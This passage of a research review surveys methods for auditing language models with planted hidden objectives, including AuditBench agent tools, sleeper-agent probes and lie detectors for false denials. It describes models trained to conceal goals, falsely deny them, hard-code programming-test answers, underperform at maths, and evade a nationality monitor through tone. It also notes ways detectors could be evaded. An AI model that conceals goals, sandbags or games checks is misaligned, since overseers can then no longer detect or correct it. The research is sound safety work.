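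The researchers also tried ranking features by how much they changed the model's behaviour. This often identified the right ones, but only if they ignored the sign of the effect, because strengthening a reward-model feature sometimes made the behaviour less likely, for reasons they did not understand.

A game with one model and four teams can't give an error rate. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that questions a model with a planted behaviour and then makes ten guesses at what the behaviour is. A run succeeds if any guess is right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and extra tool.

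| Extra tool | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Many varied prompts for raw text completion | 58.0 |
| Many varied prompts for the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many varied prefilled answers | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tool has the model continue ordinary text instead of answering in a chat. The training that discourages confession mostly covers chat answers, so a model may reveal more in other text. Marks and colleagues had already found that 11.4% of such completions revealed key information about the reward-model mistakes.

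Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On models trained on documents and then trained to imitate denials, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that were also trained to avoid example confessions, they made the agent slightly worse. Steering towards honesty made the agent worse on all the models, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence but the agent didn't follow it up. For example, one model secretly hard-coded the answers to programming tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

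An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad objective. Suppose again that one model in ten has a bad objective, and that an auditor never raises a false alarm. With a 58% success rate, 4.5% of the models in which the auditor finds nothing are bad. The hardest quarter of AuditBench consists of models trained on conversations and on examples of confessions to avoid. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%. At that rate, 8% of the models in which the auditor finds nothing would be bad, barely better than the 10% expected without an audit. No tool improved on the plain agent by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

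### Detecting misbehaviour and false denials

Researchers usually use probes to answer a narrower question than the one these auditors answer. The probes in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) predict whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, and their design resembles that of the label-free methods. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and used the difference as their direction. They then measured how far the activation at the end of a new prompt lay along that direction. The AUROC was 0.993, although the contrast pair contains nothing about years, code or security holes.

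The method's only label marks which of the two answers is bad. With a single pair, swapping that label only reverses the direction, so the label supplies the same one bit that CCS needs. To score the probe, the researchers also had to know the trigger.

The probe found nothing in a version of the model without sleeper-agent training, as it should. Other controls gave less support for the choice of contrast pair. Factual questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. On coding questions, the first principal component in the middle layers separated the prompts that triggered the behaviour from those that didn't, so almost any reasonable method would have found the difference. The researchers warn that the difference may be so prominent because of how they inserted the behaviour, and that it might not be in a model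 that became deceptive on its own. The probe also shows only that some prompts are different, not what the model will do.

Cooney's detectors look for false statements, including false denials of a hidden behaviour. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. In the prompted test, the models were instructed to lie about trivia.

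| Detector | Labelled examples it learned from | Prompted lies | Planted behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Facts completed under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | The model's honest and dishonest answers about cities, with a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | The model's honest and dishonest answers about science, with 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

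The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often on the planted models, with an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the "Did you lie?" probe. It looks useless there apparently because its threshold, which Cooney set on ordinary requests, no longer suited these models. Fine-tuning itself also seems to matter, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when Cooney put the hidden instruction about the user's gender back into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning.

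A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the planted models, scoring 0.82. It needed no training examples, but Cooney had selected lies with visible reasoning, which made them easier for it to detect. Cooney distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they can help in a wider audit. The strong hope is that they can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Such a claim would be close to a certificate, and Cooney considers this far from achievable.

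In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training on more data. They collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled each one by whether the assistant's last reply contradicts something established earlier. Typically, the assistant gives a false answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether it was accurate. They did not label which models have hidden goals. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once.

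They tested the probe on eight models with planted objectives, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B and seven of them Cooney's. They asked each model whether it had its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied, and whether it had the other models' goals, which it truthfully denied. They then removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

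| Planted behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94 |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.935 | 0.92 | 50 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.913 | 0.85 | 42 |
| Invents citations | 0.913 | 0.86 | 37 |
| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 0.91 | 17 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.830 | 0.96 | 25 |
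| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.806 | 0.97 | 48 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.626 | 0.72 | 5 |

The last column uses a threshold that flags at most 2% of honest denials. Five of the eight AUROCs are above 0.9, but at this threshold the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with Cooney's on the seven shared behaviours, leaving the written reasoning in place. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Cooney's. Linear probes on single deeper layers, trained on the same data, reached 0.74 to 0.86, so reading several layers and tokens accounts for part of the gain.

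The self-report column comes from a method that uses no training and no labels. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908. However, the method relies on the model's output, so a developer could presumably remove this signal by rewarding the model for confidently denying dishonesty. It also requires someone to name the hidden goal first.

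Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model that underperforms at maths may not believe it has the goal when the conversation contains no maths. When they put a maths question and the model's wrong answer before the denial, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.927. Their explanation is plausible, but the added exchange also puts evidence of the behaviour in the text, which makes the denial more like the lies the probe was trained on. Another detector, which uses a language model to answer questions about activations, scored 0.80 without the added exchange, so the activations seem to have contained a signal that the probe missed. If researchers treat a miss as a sign that the model didn't hold the belief, they can no longer use that model to show that the probe fails.

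In a more careful test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend the fictional cloud company only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. The model recommended it in 158 of 159 cases for enterprise customers and in none of 159 for free users, and it denied the goal to both. The denial is arguably true for free users, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials.

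This helps to rule out a shortcut. Only questions about a model's own goal concern the subject of its fine-tuning, so a probe could identify them by recognising a familiar subject. With free users the subject is the same, and the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.745. That is still above 0.5, which suggests that the subject or something like it contributes a little.

The methods differ in what they need and in what they deliver:

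| Method | Labels needed to build it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder search | None, but a person must recognise the right feature | The objective's content |
| AuditBench agent | None for plain questioning; the researchers tuned its tools on 12 models with known behaviours | A guess at the behaviour |
| Sleeper-agent probe | Which answer in each contrast pair is bad | Prompts that trigger misbehaviour |
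| Cooney's probes and classifier | Honest and dishonest answers | A false statement or denial |
| *Telling FIBS* probe | Transcripts with and without false statements | A false statement or denial |
| Self-report | None | A false denial |

A detector of false denials can still help identify a model's objective if someone lists candidates and asks the model about each one. It can't find an objective that nobody has listed, or one that the model doesn't know it has. Cooney thinks developers could probably train a model with a harmful goal that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it were honest.

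### Traces of the planting

Planting an objective in a model may leave traces that make it easier to audit than other models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. A language-model agent that saw the differences inferred the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their own models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because each behaviour was planted deliberately with narrow data.

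A detector that responds to such traces could score well without finding any objective. One check would be to fine-tune a model just as narrowly on something harmless, such as the history of bridges, and see whether the detector flags it. The cloud-company experiment includes a partial control of this type, because the weights are identical for both kinds of user and only one line of the prompt changes. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is also less useful for an objective that emerged during ordinary training, because there may be no earlier version that lacked the objective and was otherwise the same.

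### From planted objectives to natural ones

Smith and colleagues use a distinction from research on animals to explain why success on planted models may not carry over. A dog may learn that whining by the door gets it into the garden. The whining misleads its owner, who thinks it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what the opponent will believe. The second kind of deception matters most for safety, and many planted models may have only the first.

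Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It can be hard to tell whether such behaviour is a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit of tone that training happened to reinforce. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

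Planted deceptive reflexes and strategic lies may have little in common inside the model. If so, a detector that works on planted reflexes might miss strategic lies, and one that fails on planted models might still detect them.

Lie detectors can fail to transfer even between types of lie that nobody planted. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in a neutral setting, then used pressure such as threats or role-play to make them contradict their own answers. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. On the types of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins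 and colleagues suspect that their detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

*Telling FIBS* shows that this kind of failure is not inevitable. Its probes learned from about thirty times as many examples as each of the fine-tuned detectors (roughly 5,000) and transferred to hidden goals absent from the training data. But across eight models with the same base, the share of lies caught ranged from 5% to 94%. The test contains 2,442 lies, but for predicting how the probe would do on a new model, the sample size is closer to eight. Seven of those eight models also came from one research group using one method of planting objectives.

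The tests may be too easy in other ways. EleutherAI observed after a lie-detection contest that people could often fact-check the lies models had been trained to tell, without understanding the models' goals or intentions. Cooney did not train any model to evade the detectors, whereas ordinary training might reward concealment over a long period. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, as the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

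There are also good reasons for optimism. The model that Marks and colleagues trained exploited mistakes it had never practised exploiting, so planting an objective can produce more than a narrow trained response. Cooney's detectors work better on more capable models, although this result covers only prompted lies. Anthropic's researchers still hope that a model behaving well in order to deceive will have noticeably different activations from one behaving well honestly, but they call this an open question.

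Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on false statements that no researcher had planted. They asked six models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, to which such models sometimes give false answers that match the Chinese government's position. For every model except the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is encouraging evidence that the probes transfer, but the researchers discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, keeping only those that a judge considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The test also covered statements about politics rather than objectives that a model pursues.

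Even if a detector works on natural lies, its results may depend on the character the model is playing. The probe did not flag the cloud-company model's replies to free users, although the model, with the same weights, promoted the company to all enterprise users. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that an audit may find nothing if a harmful character isn't active at the time. An auditor who tested this model only as a free user could have missed its goal even with a perfect detector.
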